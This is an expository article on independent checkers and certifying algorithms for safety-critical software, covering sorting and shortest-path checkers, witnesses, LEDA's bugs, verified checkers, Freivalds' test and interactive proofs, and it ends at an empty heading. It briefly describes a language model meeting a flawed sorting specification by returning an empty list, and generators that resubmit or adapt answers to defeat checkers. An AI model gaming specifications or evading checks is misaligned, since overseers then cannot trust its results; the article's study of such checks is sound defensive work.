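# Verifying machine-generated code and calculations with independent checkers in safety-critical systems

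## What an independent checker is

An independent checker is a program that accepts or rejects a result produced by something else, called the generator. The generator can be a person, a compiler, an equation solver or a language model, and the result can be a number, a plan or a piece of code. Engineers use a checker when the generator is too complicated for anyone to be sure it is correct, but a single result is fairly easy to examine.

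*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives an example from version 4.2 of Mathematica, a commercial mathematics package. When asked for the smallest x for which x = 1 and x = 2, the package returned 2, although no such number exists. Finding the fault would require searching the source code of a very large program, but substituting 2 into x = 1 is enough to reject the answer.

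Checkers matter most in safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or do severe damage. Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* (2002) lists heart pacemakers, insulin pumps and the flight controls of the Boeing 777, as well as the electricity supply, because a widespread power loss endangers health and safety. Knight also considers software safety-critical if it only helps to design or build such a system. In 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned reactor operators of 150 reported errors in two structural analysis programs, but it did not know how nuclear plants had used those programs in their safety analyses.

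The calculations are often easy to describe. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, a program converts the movement of the pilot's controls into angles for the rudder, elevators and ailerons. An insulin pump may compute a dose from the patient's blood sugar and the insulin still active from earlier doses. Grid operators compute how much power each station should deliver to meet demand without overloading any line.

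For a long time, the machine-generated code in safety-critical systems came mainly from compilers, which translate source code into instructions for the processor. Model-based code generators then automated an earlier step. A control engineer draws the controller as a diagram of connected blocks, and the tool writes the source code. Both kinds of tool follow fixed rules, which engineers can at least study. A language model can write a program from a request in plain English, but no fixed rules link the request to the program.

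*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "vibe coding" with vericoding, where the model receives a formal statement of the task and must return code with a proof that a machine can check. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes a programming language with a language model inside the compiler. The programmer specifies what the result must be, the model supplies the implementation, and a verifier flags whatever the model cannot justify.

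### What a sorting checker has to test

A checker needs a specification to compare the result with. The specification consists of a precondition (which inputs are allowed) and a postcondition (what must then be true of the output). The usual teaching example is sorting a list of numbers. The precondition is that the input is a list of numbers. The postcondition is that the output is in ascending order and is a permutation of the input, meaning it contains the same numbers, each as many times as in the input.

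A sorting program's output must be in order and contain the same numbers as the input, and it can meet one requirement while failing the other. Exercises in UT Austin's *Specifications for a Sorting Program* show both failures. In one, the input is 7, 5, 2, 3, 6 and the output is 2, 7, 5, 6, 3, which has the right numbers in the wrong order. In another, the input is 7, 7, 2, 3, 6 and the output is 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, which is in order but is missing one 7 and includes a 5 that was not in the input.

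Gyurova (2015) observes in *Efficient and Proven Verification of Unreliable Hardware Executions of Classic Algorithms* that most programmers first think of checking that a sorted output is in order, and rarely think of checking that it is a permutation of the input. The table compares a full check with three shortcuts, using Gyurova's input of 1, 5, 2 and a few added outputs.

| Output | In order | In order, and every number occurs in the input | In order, and same sum as the input | In order, and same numbers with the same counts |
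|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5 (right) | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| empty list | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| 1, 2, 2 | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| 1, 2, 4 | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| 1, 3, 4 | accept | reject | accept | reject |

The test for order is a partial checker because it tests only one of the required properties. It passes the empty list because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. A checker is sound for a property if it never accepts a result that violates that property. The test is therefore sound for order but not for sorting, where it accepts some wrong results, called false acceptances. Even comparing the two lists as sets is not enough, since 1, 2, 2, 5 contains the same set of numbers as 1, 5, 2. Gyurova found this mistake in the examples that accompany formal verification tools.

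Gyurova's project ran programs on processors pushed beyond their rated speed and checked the results on a separate, reliable machine. In most of the sorting errors, the output was not a permutation of the input, which is the condition people forget to check.

A false rejection is the opposite error, in which the checker rejects a correct result. Suppose the task is to sort 32, 12 and 41 by their last digit. Both 41, 32, 12 and 41, 12, 32 are correct, but a checker that compares the output with one stored answer will reject the other. A badly written specification has the same effect. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of language models that write specifications, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification so convoluted that it excluded correct solutions.

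The full check on sorting takes little computation. A program can count how often each number occurs in the output and compare the counts with those for the input. This takes time proportional to the length n of the list, whereas sorting by comparisons takes time proportional to n log n. The gain is modest, and in some of Gyurova's timings the checker was slower than the sort. The difference is much larger for a system of n linear equations. Solving it by the standard method takes on the order of n³ operations, while substituting the solution back into the equations takes on the order of n².

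Some checkers accept a small chance of error in return for simplicity. UC Davis' *Lecture 11* tests whether the lists a₁, …, a_N and b₁, …, b_N are permutations of each other by comparing two products, P(x) = (x − a₁)(x − a₂)…(x − a_N) and Q(x) = (x − b₁)(x − b₂)…(x − b_N), at random values of x. For the lists 1, 5, 2 and 1, 2, 4 with x = 7, the products are 6 × 2 × 5 = 60 and 6 × 5 × 3 = 90, so the lists are not permutations of each other. When two lists of N numbers are not permutations, their products agree for at most N − 1 values of x, so a random choice from a large range will almost always reveal the difference.

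The generator can supply a witness, extra output that lets the checker confirm the answer without redoing the work. For example, a sorting program could attach to each number its position in the original list. The checker then looks up each position and checks that none is repeated or missing.

A proof checker can accept a program that doesn't do what its specification was meant to require. Bursuc and colleagues gave language models a specification meant to describe sorting a list and removing the duplicates. It required the output to be in order and to contain a number exactly when that number is in the input and occurs once in the output. One model wrote a program that returns the empty list for every input. This meets the specification because an empty list counts as in order and contains no numbers, so both sides of the "exactly when" are false for every number. The model proved this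 in Lean, a proof assistant (a program whose small core checks formal proofs step by step), and Lean accepted the proof.

Lean correctly accepted the proof, but the theorem was the wrong one. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) gives a sound version of the same task, in which the output must be sorted and a permutation of the input with its duplicates removed. An empty list then passes only when the input is also empty.

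### One output, a program, or a system in operation

A checker can examine a single output using only the input, the answer and perhaps a witness, so it does not matter how the generator works or whether its algorithm is correct. McConnell and colleagues recommend this approach because showing that one output is correct is often easy even when showing that the whole program is correct is hard. The assurance covers only that output, so each run needs its own check, and if the generator crashes there is nothing to check.

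Engineers can also try to prove the program correct before anyone uses it, and a successful proof covers every allowed input. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) proves separately that, for every input list, the sorting function's output is a permutation of that list and is in order. Such proofs require a precise mathematical meaning for the programming language, and McConnell and colleagues noted in 2010 that C, C++ and Java lacked one. They suggest proving the checker correct instead, since it is usually much simpler than the program it checks.

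Other faults appear only in a system's behaviour over time. Each dose from an insulin pump may be acceptable while the night's total is too high. A runtime monitor is a checker that watches a running system and intervenes when a limit is about to be broken. It must decide before that happens and have a safe response, such as stopping the pump or handing control to a simpler program. Gyurova's system could rerun a rejected calculation on the reliable machine. An aircraft on final approach may not have time for that, so false rejections can be dangerous.

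### Why testing falls short

The most common way to gain confidence in a program is to run it on selected inputs and look at the results. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra asks what would justify trusting a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ pairs of such integers, about 18 million billion, so a complete test at a billion multiplications per second would take around seven months. For 64-bit integers, it would take some 10²² years. The manuscript *EWD268* concludes that tests can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none.

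Functions with few possible inputs are an exception, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, because testing every input amounts to a proof. A controller that reads several sensors many times a second has far too many possible inputs to test them all.

Widely used code can still contain bugs. TimSort is the default sorting routine in Java, Android and Python, and de Gouw and de Boer say it runs on billions of devices and services. They tried to prove the Java version correct but couldn't, because it had a bug. According to *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken* (2015), the bug makes the program crash under certain conditions. The researchers fixed it and proved by machine that the new version does not have this bug, which is narrower than proving that it always sorts correctly.

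Testing also requires a way to tell right results from wrong ones. The software meant to shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain passed only 48% of its test cases. Knight explains that in many of the other cases, nobody could determine whether the system had passed. A checker removes this obstacle because it accepts or rejects the result for any input, even when nobody knows the right answer in advance.

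Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. This result, known as Rice's theorem, means that no single tool can decide for every program and specification whether they match. A tool that examines whole programs must therefore give some wrong verdicts, leave some programs undecided, restrict the programs it accepts, or require a proof along with the code.

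### What an acceptance rests on

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a checker's acceptance to be reliable. It includes the checker, the specification, the model of the machine that a proof relies on, and the hardware. It doesn't include the generator, which is why the method is attractive. McConnell and colleagues point out that a strict proof of a program would have to extend to the processor, the operating system and the compiler, and the same is true of a proof about a checker.

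Hardware can be at fault, too. One version of the Pentium processor gave wrong results for some divisions because a lookup table in the chip was incomplete. A checker that repeated the division on the same chip could have got the same wrong result and accepted it. Gyurova's separate machine for the checker guards against this kind of shared fault.

An independent checker does not help when the specification is wrong. Knight links defective specifications to many serious failures. In Knight's account, NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because part of the ground software used the wrong system of units, and nobody had checked the assumption about units. A checker written under the same assumption would have accepted the numbers.

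## Algorithms that prove each answer

A certifying algorithm returns a witness with every answer. When McConnell and colleagues surveyed the field in 2010, they knew of more than a hundred, including ones for the usual problems in an introductory algorithms course.

A small example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both. Euclid's algorithm finds it by repeated division with remainder. For 1071 and 462 the steps are:

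- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21

The answer is 21, the last nonzero remainder. An extended version of the algorithm also works backwards to produce a witness. The middle line gives 21 = 462 − 3 × 147, and replacing 147 with 1071 − 2 × 462 gives 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071. The witness is the pair of multipliers, 7 and −3.

The checker first confirms that 21 divides both 1071 (51 times) and 462 (22 times), so 21 is a common divisor. It then computes 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071 = 3234 − 3213 = 21. Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 must also divide this difference, so no common divisor is larger than 21.

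Both tests are necessary. Suppose a faulty generator returns 7. This passes the division test, but no multipliers can satisfy the equation, because any sum of multiples of 1071 and 462 is a multiple of 21. If the generator instead returns 42, with the witness 42 = 14 × 462 − 6 × 1071, the equation holds, but dividing 1071 by 42 leaves a remainder of 21, so the checker rejects the answer. The checker would also reject the correct answer, 21, if the generator supplied the wrong multipliers, so a rejection means that either the answer or the witness is wrong.

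### What a witness must establish

Let x be the input, y the answer and w the witness. The precondition is φ(x) and the postcondition is ψ(x, y). The witness predicate W(x, y, w) is the condition that the checker tests. An acceptance is worth something only if the following implication, known as the witness property, holds for all x, y and w:

φ(x) ∧ W(x, y, w) ⟹ ψ(x, y)

For an algorithm that returns g as the greatest common divisor of a and b, φ requires a and b to be non-negative integers that are not both zero. W requires g to divide both a and b and to equal sa + tb, where s and t are the multipliers in the witness. ψ requires g to be the greatest common divisor of a and b.

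McConnell and colleagues also require W to be easy to test and the witness property to have a simple proof. This rules out two useless kinds of witness. A program could output a complete record of its own run, which is easy to replay, but proving that such a run gives the right answer amounts to proving the program correct. If W is ψ itself, the witness property is trivial, but testing W means solving the original problem. They do not define "easy" and "simple" exactly, and they accept that what counts as a certifying algorithm is partly a matter of taste.

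Producing a witness can take little extra code. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* adds two lines to bubble sort, a simple method that repeatedly swaps neighbouring numbers. The lines create a list of original positions and repeat every swap on it, which produces the witness for sorting described earlier. Since W depends on the specification and not on the sorting method, one checker can serve every sorting program that supplies this witness.

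Certifying algorithms come in three kinds, which differ in how they treat inputs that violate the precondition.

| Kind | Must halt on | What an accepted answer y proves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | every input | ψ(x, y) | colouring a planar graph with five colours |
| Ordinary | every input | ψ(x, y), or the input violates φ | binary search |
| Weak | inputs that satisfy φ | ψ(x, y), or the input violates φ | random search for values that make a formula true |

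Strong and ordinary algorithms may also return a special symbol, ⊥, with a witness that the input violates the precondition.

The colouring example concerns graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. A graph is planar if it can be drawn without any lines crossing. Given any graph, the strong algorithm returns either a colouring in which no line joins two points of the same colour, or a proof that the graph is not planar. The algorithm can return a correct colouring for a non-planar graph, so it does not detect every violation of the precondition. The random search in the last row never stops if no suitable values exist, and a user waiting for it cannot tell whether it is slow or will never stop.

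In binary search, a violated precondition can go unnoticed. The task is to decide whether a number z occurs in a list A[1], …, A[n], and the precondition is that the list is in ascending order. The program compares z with the middle number, discards the half that cannot contain z, and repeats. If it finds z, the witness is the position. Otherwise the witness is a position i with A[i] < z < A[i+1]. In an ordered list, this proves that z is absent, because everything up to A[i] is too small and everything from A[i+1] onwards is too large.

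Now suppose the list is 2, 8, 5, 7, 9 and z is 8. The program reads 5, then 7, then 9, and reports that 8 is not in the list, with i = 4 as the witness. The checker confirms that 7 < 8 < 9 and accepts, although 8 is the second number in the list, which neither program read. Checking the order would mean reading all n numbers, which would take far longer than the binary search, since that needs only about log₂ n steps. The acceptance proves only that 8 is absent if the list is in order, and something else has to guarantee the order.

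### A shortest-path checker with a hidden assumption

A precondition can also be missing from the checker's description. Consider a program that computes the shortest distance D(v) from a starting point s to every other point v in a road network. Each road from u to v has a length, or cost, c(u, v). McConnell and colleagues give three conditions for a checker to test:

- D(s) = 0.
- D(v) ≤ D(u) + c(u, v) for every road from u to v.
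- Every point v other than s has a road leading into it from some u with D(v) = D(u) + c(u, v).

The inequality ensures that no stated distance is too long. Along any route from s, the stated distance grows by at most the length of each road, so D(v) cannot exceed the length of the shortest route. The last condition ensures that no stated distance is too short. When the roads this condition describes are followed backwards from v, D falls at each step until the path reaches s, and this path is a real route of length D(v).

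That argument works only if every cost is positive. Suppose a road of cost 1 leads from s to u, and roads of cost 0 lead from u to v and back. The true distance to both u and v is 1. A faulty program that returns 0 for both still passes all three tests, because the zero-cost road from v appears to justify the distance to u, and the one from u appears to justify the distance to v. Following these roads backwards goes round the cycle forever and never reaches s.

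To fix this, the program adds a number k for each point to its witness, and the checker requires k(u) < k(v) whenever a road of cost 0 from u justifies the distance to v. The circle would then need both k(u) < k(v) and k(v) < k(u), which is impossible. In *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, Rizkallah proves a checker for non-negative costs correct and lists all its assumptions, including that every road joins two points of the network, that s belongs to the network, and that points without a route from s have infinite distance. If a programmer copied the three-condition checker into a system with zero costs, it could accept wrong distances even if its code matched the published conditions exactly.

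### Proving that nothing better exists

In an optimisation problem, it is usually easy to show that an answer satisfies the constraints. For many problems, a short witness is also enough to prove that no other answer is better, without comparing it with all of them.

A linear program is the problem of finding the largest value of a linear expression under linear limits. One example is to maximise 4x₁ + 3x₂ where x₁ and x₂ are non-negative, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 and 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5. A solver returns x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, which give 13. Substitution shows that these values satisfy the limits, but not that 13 is the maximum. The witness is a pair of multipliers, 2 for x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 and 1 for 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5. Multiplying each limit by its multiplier and adding the results gives 4x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 13, so 13 is the maximum.

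In general, the problem is to maximise cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0. The witness is a list y of non-negative multipliers with yᵀA ≥ cᵀ. For every allowed x,

cᵀx ≤ yᵀAx ≤ yᵀb.

The left inequality holds because x is non-negative, and the right one holds because y is non-negative. If the solver's answer x* satisfies cᵀx* = yᵀb, it reaches the upper bound and is therefore optimal. Finding the best multipliers is itself a linear program, called the dual. Whenever both programs have allowed solutions, a matching pair x* and y exists. This is harder to prove, but a user who has the pair does not need the proof.

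Practical solvers such as CPLEX and SoPlex calculate with rounded numbers, so the two sides rarely agree exactly. In the method McConnell and colleagues describe, the solver also reports which variables and limits determine its solution, and a checker uses that information to recompute x* and y in exact fractions. If both x* and y are allowed, the solution is optimal. If not, an exact method can continue from the solver's result. This mostly limits the slow exact arithmetic to the check.

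Similar bounds exist for problems whose solutions must be whole numbers. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a dating service that wants to arrange as many dates as possible with no client on more than one. If each client is drawn as a point and each possible couple as a line between two points, such a set of couples is called a matching. Algorithms for finding the largest matching are complicated.

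The witness gives every client a whole-number label. Whenever two clients could date each other, at least one must have label 1 or both must share a label of 2 or more. Let nᵢ be the number of clients with label i. Each client can be in at most one couple, so at most n₁ couples include a client with label 1. Clients who share a label i ≥ 2 can form at most ⌊nᵢ/2⌋ couples with each other, where the brackets mean rounding down. No matching can therefore have more than n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + … couples, and a matching that reaches this number is the largest possible. If three clients could all date each other, giving each the label 2 proves that they can form at most ⌊3/2⌋ = 1 couple.

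### The planarity bug in LEDA

Certifying algorithms became a design principle after a bug in LEDA, a C++ library of data structures and algorithms that Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher began in 1989. In 1991 the developers added a program that decides whether a graph is planar. It implemented a well-known and correct algorithm, and they had tested it on a few graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, with a drawing of it without crossings. Mehlhorn and Näher needed some days to find the bug.

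The program already returned an embedding for planar graphs, but only the verdict for non-planar ones. Mehlhorn and Näher decided that a program should prove its answers in a way the user can easily check. Kuratowski's theorem states that every non-planar graph contains one of two small patterns, possibly with extra points along the lines, so the program could return such a pattern as proof. One pattern has five points all joined to each other. The other has three points each joined to three others, as in the puzzle of connecting three houses to three utilities without crossing pipes.

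A very simple program can find such a pattern by going through the lines one by one and deleting each line whose removal leaves the graph non-planar. The remaining lines form one of the two patterns. The program runs the planarity test for each line, and the test may be faulty, but the checker examines the resulting pattern directly. This method takes time proportional to the square of the graph's size, so Mehlhorn and Näher later developed a faster one.

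For a planar graph, the witness lists the lines around each point in anticlockwise order. The checker follows these lists to trace the border of each region, then counts the regions. For a connected graph with n points, m lines and f regions, the lists describe a drawing without crossings exactly when n + f = m + 2. If such a graph has 8 points and 11 lines, for example, the checker must count 5 regions.

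The same formula shows why the five-point pattern cannot be planar. It has 10 lines, so a drawing would need 7 regions. Each region has at least three lines on its border and each line borders at most two regions, so there can be at most 6 regions. To trust a non-planar verdict, a user needs only the easy half of Kuratowski's theorem, that any graph containing one of the patterns is non-planar. Only the programmer needs the harder half, that every non-planar graph contains one of the patterns, because the program has to find one.

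McConnell and colleagues report the sizes of two LEDA programs and their checkers.

| Problem | Lines in the program | Lines in the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Largest matching | 280 | 26 |
| Planarity | 900 | 130 |

The planarity checker has 35 lines of code for planar graphs and 95 for non-planar ones. But certification multiplies the running time for planarity by a factor of between 2 and 10.

*Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) reports that by 2010 nobody had found an error in LEDA's graph algorithms for several years, despite intensive commercial and academic use. This record is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the checkers contributed, because the developers had also reimplemented the algorithms when they made them certifying, and running the checkers was optional.

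Fast certifying algorithms took longer to find for some problems. In 2010, McConnell and colleagues knew of no certifying algorithm as fast as the best ordinary one for testing whether a graph stays connected after the removal of any two points. Researchers have since found one. According to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, it is faster than the standard test on graphs that lack this property.

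### Which problems can have certifying algorithms

McConnell and colleagues prove that every deterministic program with a formal correctness proof has a weakly certifying version that takes at most a constant factor longer. If the precondition allows every input, the new version is strongly certifying.

The new program runs the old one and returns a witness consisting of the old program's text, the proof that it is correct, and a record of its run on input x. The checker verifies the proof with a proof checker and replays the record with an interpreter for the programming language. If both succeed, a correct program produced y from x, so y satisfies the postcondition whenever x satisfies the precondition. Proof-carrying code, which a later section covers, similarly attaches a proof to a program.

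This theorem is of little practical help because it needs a correctness proof of the whole program, which certifying algorithms are meant to avoid. The checker also saves no work, since it has to repeat the calculation step by step, and it contains both a proof checker and an interpreter. McConnell and colleagues still find the theorem reassuring because it means the search for a witness is never hopeless in principle. However, it does not guarantee the short or natural witness that an engineer needs.

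The theorem guarantees only the weak kind because some tasks have no ordinary or strong certifying algorithm. One example is running a given program s on an input x and returning the result, with the precondition that s halts on x. An interpreter can do this, and if s never halts, neither does the interpreter. That is acceptable because the input violates the precondition. An ordinary certifying algorithm, however, would have to halt on every input.

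Suppose an algorithm H always halted, and H(s, x) equalled the output of s on x whenever s halts on x. Let P be a program that takes a program text t, computes H(t, t) and returns something different. P always halts because H does. Let p be the text of P. Then H(p, p) must equal P's output on p, but P returns something different from H(p, p), so H cannot exist.

Limits on the size of the witness further restrict which problems can have certifying algorithms. The survey reports a suggestion from colleagues that a witness's length should be at most polynomial in the length of the input, and that checking it should take polynomial time. Under this rule, a yes-or-no problem can have a certifying algorithm only if it belongs to both NP and coNP, because the algorithm needs a witness for either answer. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly,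 and coNP is the corresponding class for "no".

A logical formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. Such an assignment is a short witness for a "yes" answer. If every "no" answer also had a short witness, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most computer scientists doubt. McConnell and colleagues reject the requirement that witnesses be short, both for this reason and because certification has worked for optimisation problems where no short witness is guaranteed.

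Individual cases of a hard problem can still have short proofs that an answer is correct. *frb100-40 After Two Decades (2026)* concerns a benchmark graph with 4,000 points, where the task is to choose as many points as possible with no line between any two. This problem is NP-hard in general. The points fall into 100 groups of 40, and all points in the same group are joined to each other, so a solution can contain at most one point from each group, or 100 in total. The paper lists 100 points, and a scan of all 572,774 lines found none that joins two of them. The list is therefore optimal, regardless of how it was found.

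Other problems lack such a convenient structure. In *Guaranteed indirect delivery in directed networks (2026)*, a single example network proves that a certain value is achievable, but proving that no network does better requires ruling out every alternative, with a proof for every branch that the search program skipped.

### Proving the checkers correct

LEDA's developers used to argue that their checkers were simple enough to be obviously correct. Around 2000, Mehlhorn and Harald Ganzinger tried and failed to formally prove some of the checkers correct. A later team succeeded, and found that the 26-line matching checker was wrong because it never tested whether the pairs in the answer were edges of the graph.

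The checker, as printed by Abdulaziz and colleagues, uses only the number of couples in the answer, not the couples themselves. Suppose a dating service could pair A with B, B with C, and C with D. Giving B and C the label 1 proves that at most two dates are possible. The correct answer is A with B and C with D. The checker would also accept A with B and B with C, because this list also has two entries, even though it is not a matching, since B is on two dates.

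In *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013) verified checkers for connectedness, shortest paths and matching. For each checker, they used VCC, an automatic verifier for C programs, to prove that for every input that satisfies the precondition, the checker halts and accepts exactly when W holds. They proved the witness property in the proof assistant Isabelle. Together, the proofs guarantee that an accepted answer satisfies the postcondition if the input satisfies the precondition.

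The three checkers total 292 lines of C, and each line needed about 6.7 lines of annotations and proofs. The framework and its first example took several months. In the matching checker, proving that a sum could not exceed the largest number the computer can store was harder than proving that the sum was right.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- VCC, the tools it relies on and Isabelle's core work correctly.
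- The statements that the team translated by hand from VCC to Isabelle mean the same in both. The team entered the Isabelle results in VCC as axioms, which VCC does not check.
- The input satisfies the precondition. For matching, this means a well-formed graph in which no line occurs twice or joins a point to itself.
- The compiler and the processor run the C code as its mathematical model predicts.

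The proofs are also about C versions of the checkers, which store graphs in a simple way, whereas LEDA is written in C++. Abdulaziz and colleagues state that nobody verified the C++ program.

In *Verification of Certifying Computations through AutoCorres and Simpl*, Noschinski, Rizkallah and Mehlhorn moved the whole proof into Isabelle. This replaced VCC in the trusted base with a much simpler program that translates C into Isabelle. They verified the connectedness checker again, along with the part of the planarity checker that handles non-planar graphs.

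The work exposed a weakness in the connectedness checker that Alkassar and colleagues had already verified. The witness for a connected graph is a tree that links all the points, with each point's depth in the tree. The checker stored these depths in a 16-bit number, which can't exceed 65,535. Some very large connected graphs have only deeper trees, so the checker could never accept the correct answer for them. The earlier proof that the checker accepts exactly the valid witnesses still held, but the team had deliberately not proved that every correct answer has a valid witness. In a safety-critical system, such a gap could make the checker reject a correct answer when it is needed.

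Closing this gap requires a proof about the generator. The team had briefly considered verifying LEDA's matching program and estimated that it would take several person-years. By 2019, Abdulaziz and colleagues had largely finished verifying the underlying algorithm in Isabelle, though they had not verified LEDA's own code.

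## Checking answers from language models

The witness property doesn't depend on how an answer was generated, so witness checking also works for language models. If a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21 and supplies the multipliers −3 and 7, the checker's acceptance proves the same thing as it does for Euclid's algorithm. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) describes AI systems that write code and proofs as a statistical proposer followed by a deductive verifier. Whether the proposer has learned something about the problem or is guessing correctly by chance doesn't affect the correctness of what the verifier accepts, though a poor model will produce few acceptable answers.

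Independent checking fails for many tasks that people give to language models because those tasks have no formal postcondition. For example, a summary of a patient's record should contain everything the next doctor needs, but nobody has stated that condition precisely enough for a program to test. A partial checker could confirm that every dose in the summary also appears in the record, but this check would not detect a missing allergy.

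*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* argues that no verifier can exist for learning from experience, because the output can't be proved correct or incorrect from axioms and definitions. For example, a grid operator can check today that a schedule meets the forecast demand without overloading a line, but no calculation can prove that the forecast is right.

### Checking a program by running it again

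Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed a way to check programs that return no witness in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1989). Their checker receives a program P and an input x, and it may also run P on other inputs of its choice. It uses random numbers and must meet two conditions, where k is a number the user chooses:

- If P is right on every input, the checker accepts P(x) with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.
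- If P(x) is wrong, the checker rejects it with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

If P(x) is right but P is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject. A rejection is therefore evidence that P has a bug somewhere, but P(x) may still be correct. Blum and Kannan also require the checker to be faster than any known program for the problem, not counting the time P takes, so that it cannot solve the problem itself.

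Graph isomorphism is one example. Two graphs G and H are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose a program P reports that they are not isomorphic. The checker picks G or H at random, randomly renames its points, and runs P to test whether the result is isomorphic to G. A correct P outputs yes exactly when the checker picked G. If G and H are isomorphic, the renamed graph has the same probability distribution whichever graph the checker picked, so P gives the expected answer only half the time. The probability that a wrong report passes k rounds is therefore 2⁻ᵏ.

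Unlike a certifying algorithm, Blum and Kannan's method works with an unmodified generator, at the price of extra runs.

Language models do not fit the definition well. The guarantee that correct answers will be accepted applies only to a program that is right on every input, which no language model is. The definition also assumes that P is a fixed function, but a language model can answer the same question differently each time. This variation does not matter in the coin-toss example, because nothing in the question reveals the toss. But other checkers of this kind compare P's answers on related inputs, and a generator that adapts its later answers to the earlier ones could defeat them.

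### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

In the 1970s Rusins Freivalds found a test for matrix products that needs neither a witness nor extra runs. Given two n × n matrices A and B and a claimed product C, the checker picks a column r of n random bits. It computes Br, then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. If C is the true product, the two always agree.

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a language model returns 51 instead of 50. There are four possible choices of r:

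| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

Half of the choices of r expose the error, and the fraction is never lower for matrices of any size. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has a nonzero entry Dᵢⱼ in some row i and column j. When all the bits of r except the j-th are fixed, the i-th entry of Dr is a fixed number plus Dᵢⱼ times the j-th bit. That entry is therefore nonzero for at least one value of the j-th bit, and the check then rejects C. With fresh random bits in each round, a wrong product passes k rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds.

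This bound applies to one submission. If a model keeps submitting wrong products until one passes, the risk of accepting a wrong product could rise to about one in a thousand over a thousand attempts at 20 rounds each. The bits must also be unpredictable, because a generator that could predict the checker would use (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column and still pass.

Each round of the check takes on the order of n² operations, while the schoolbook method of multiplying matrices takes on the order of n³. For decades, many researchers expected a better method to bring multiplication down to almost n², which would have left the checker with little advantage. In November 2026, OpenAI released a machine-generated proof that the exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so the check provably takes fewer operations than multiplying once the matrices are large enough.

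*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for multiplying two n × n matrices, even if additions are free. One round of Freivalds' test, which checks whether AB = C by comparing A(Br) with Cr for a random vector r of zeros and ones, takes n² multiplications, since Br and Cr need only additions. Under this bound, one round takes fewer multiplications or divisions than any method of computing the product when n is above 16, but 20 rounds are guaranteed to take fewer only when n is above 2.56 million. At ordinary sizes, 20 rounds still take fewer multiplications than the methods people use. For n = 1,000, they take 20 million, while the schoolbook method takes a billion.

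### Interactive proofs

In the graph example, it would not help P to be infinitely powerful or hostile, because it would still have to guess a coin toss. An exchange with this property is an interactive proof. A prover, who may be dishonest, tries to convince a checker with limited computing time that a claim is true, and the checker asks questions and then decides. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the standard conditions:

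- **Completeness:** if the claim is true and the prover is honest, the checker accepts with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, the checker rejects with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever the prover does.

The two error probabilities, ε_c and ε_s, must add up to less than 1.

Interaction greatly extends what a checker can verify. A formula that no assignment makes true probably has no short witness in general, but it has an interactive proof. The *State of the Art Report* (2023) on verified computation recounts Adi Shamir's 1992 proof that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input, including everything in NP and coNP.

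Shamir's theorem sets no limit on how long the prover may take, which makes it hard to use directly. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses doubly efficient interactive proofs, where an honest prover needs only polynomial time and the checker needs little more time than it takes to read the input. These proofs are sound even against dishonest provers with unlimited computing power. Interactive arguments are sound only against provers that run in polynomial time.

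A dialogue convinces only the checker that chose the questions, so a third party who wants to check the answer later has to repeat the dialogue. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) mentions the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, which turns a dialogue into a fixed certificate. The certificate's soundness then depends on the assumption that certain computations are too hard for the prover.

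### Self-Proving models

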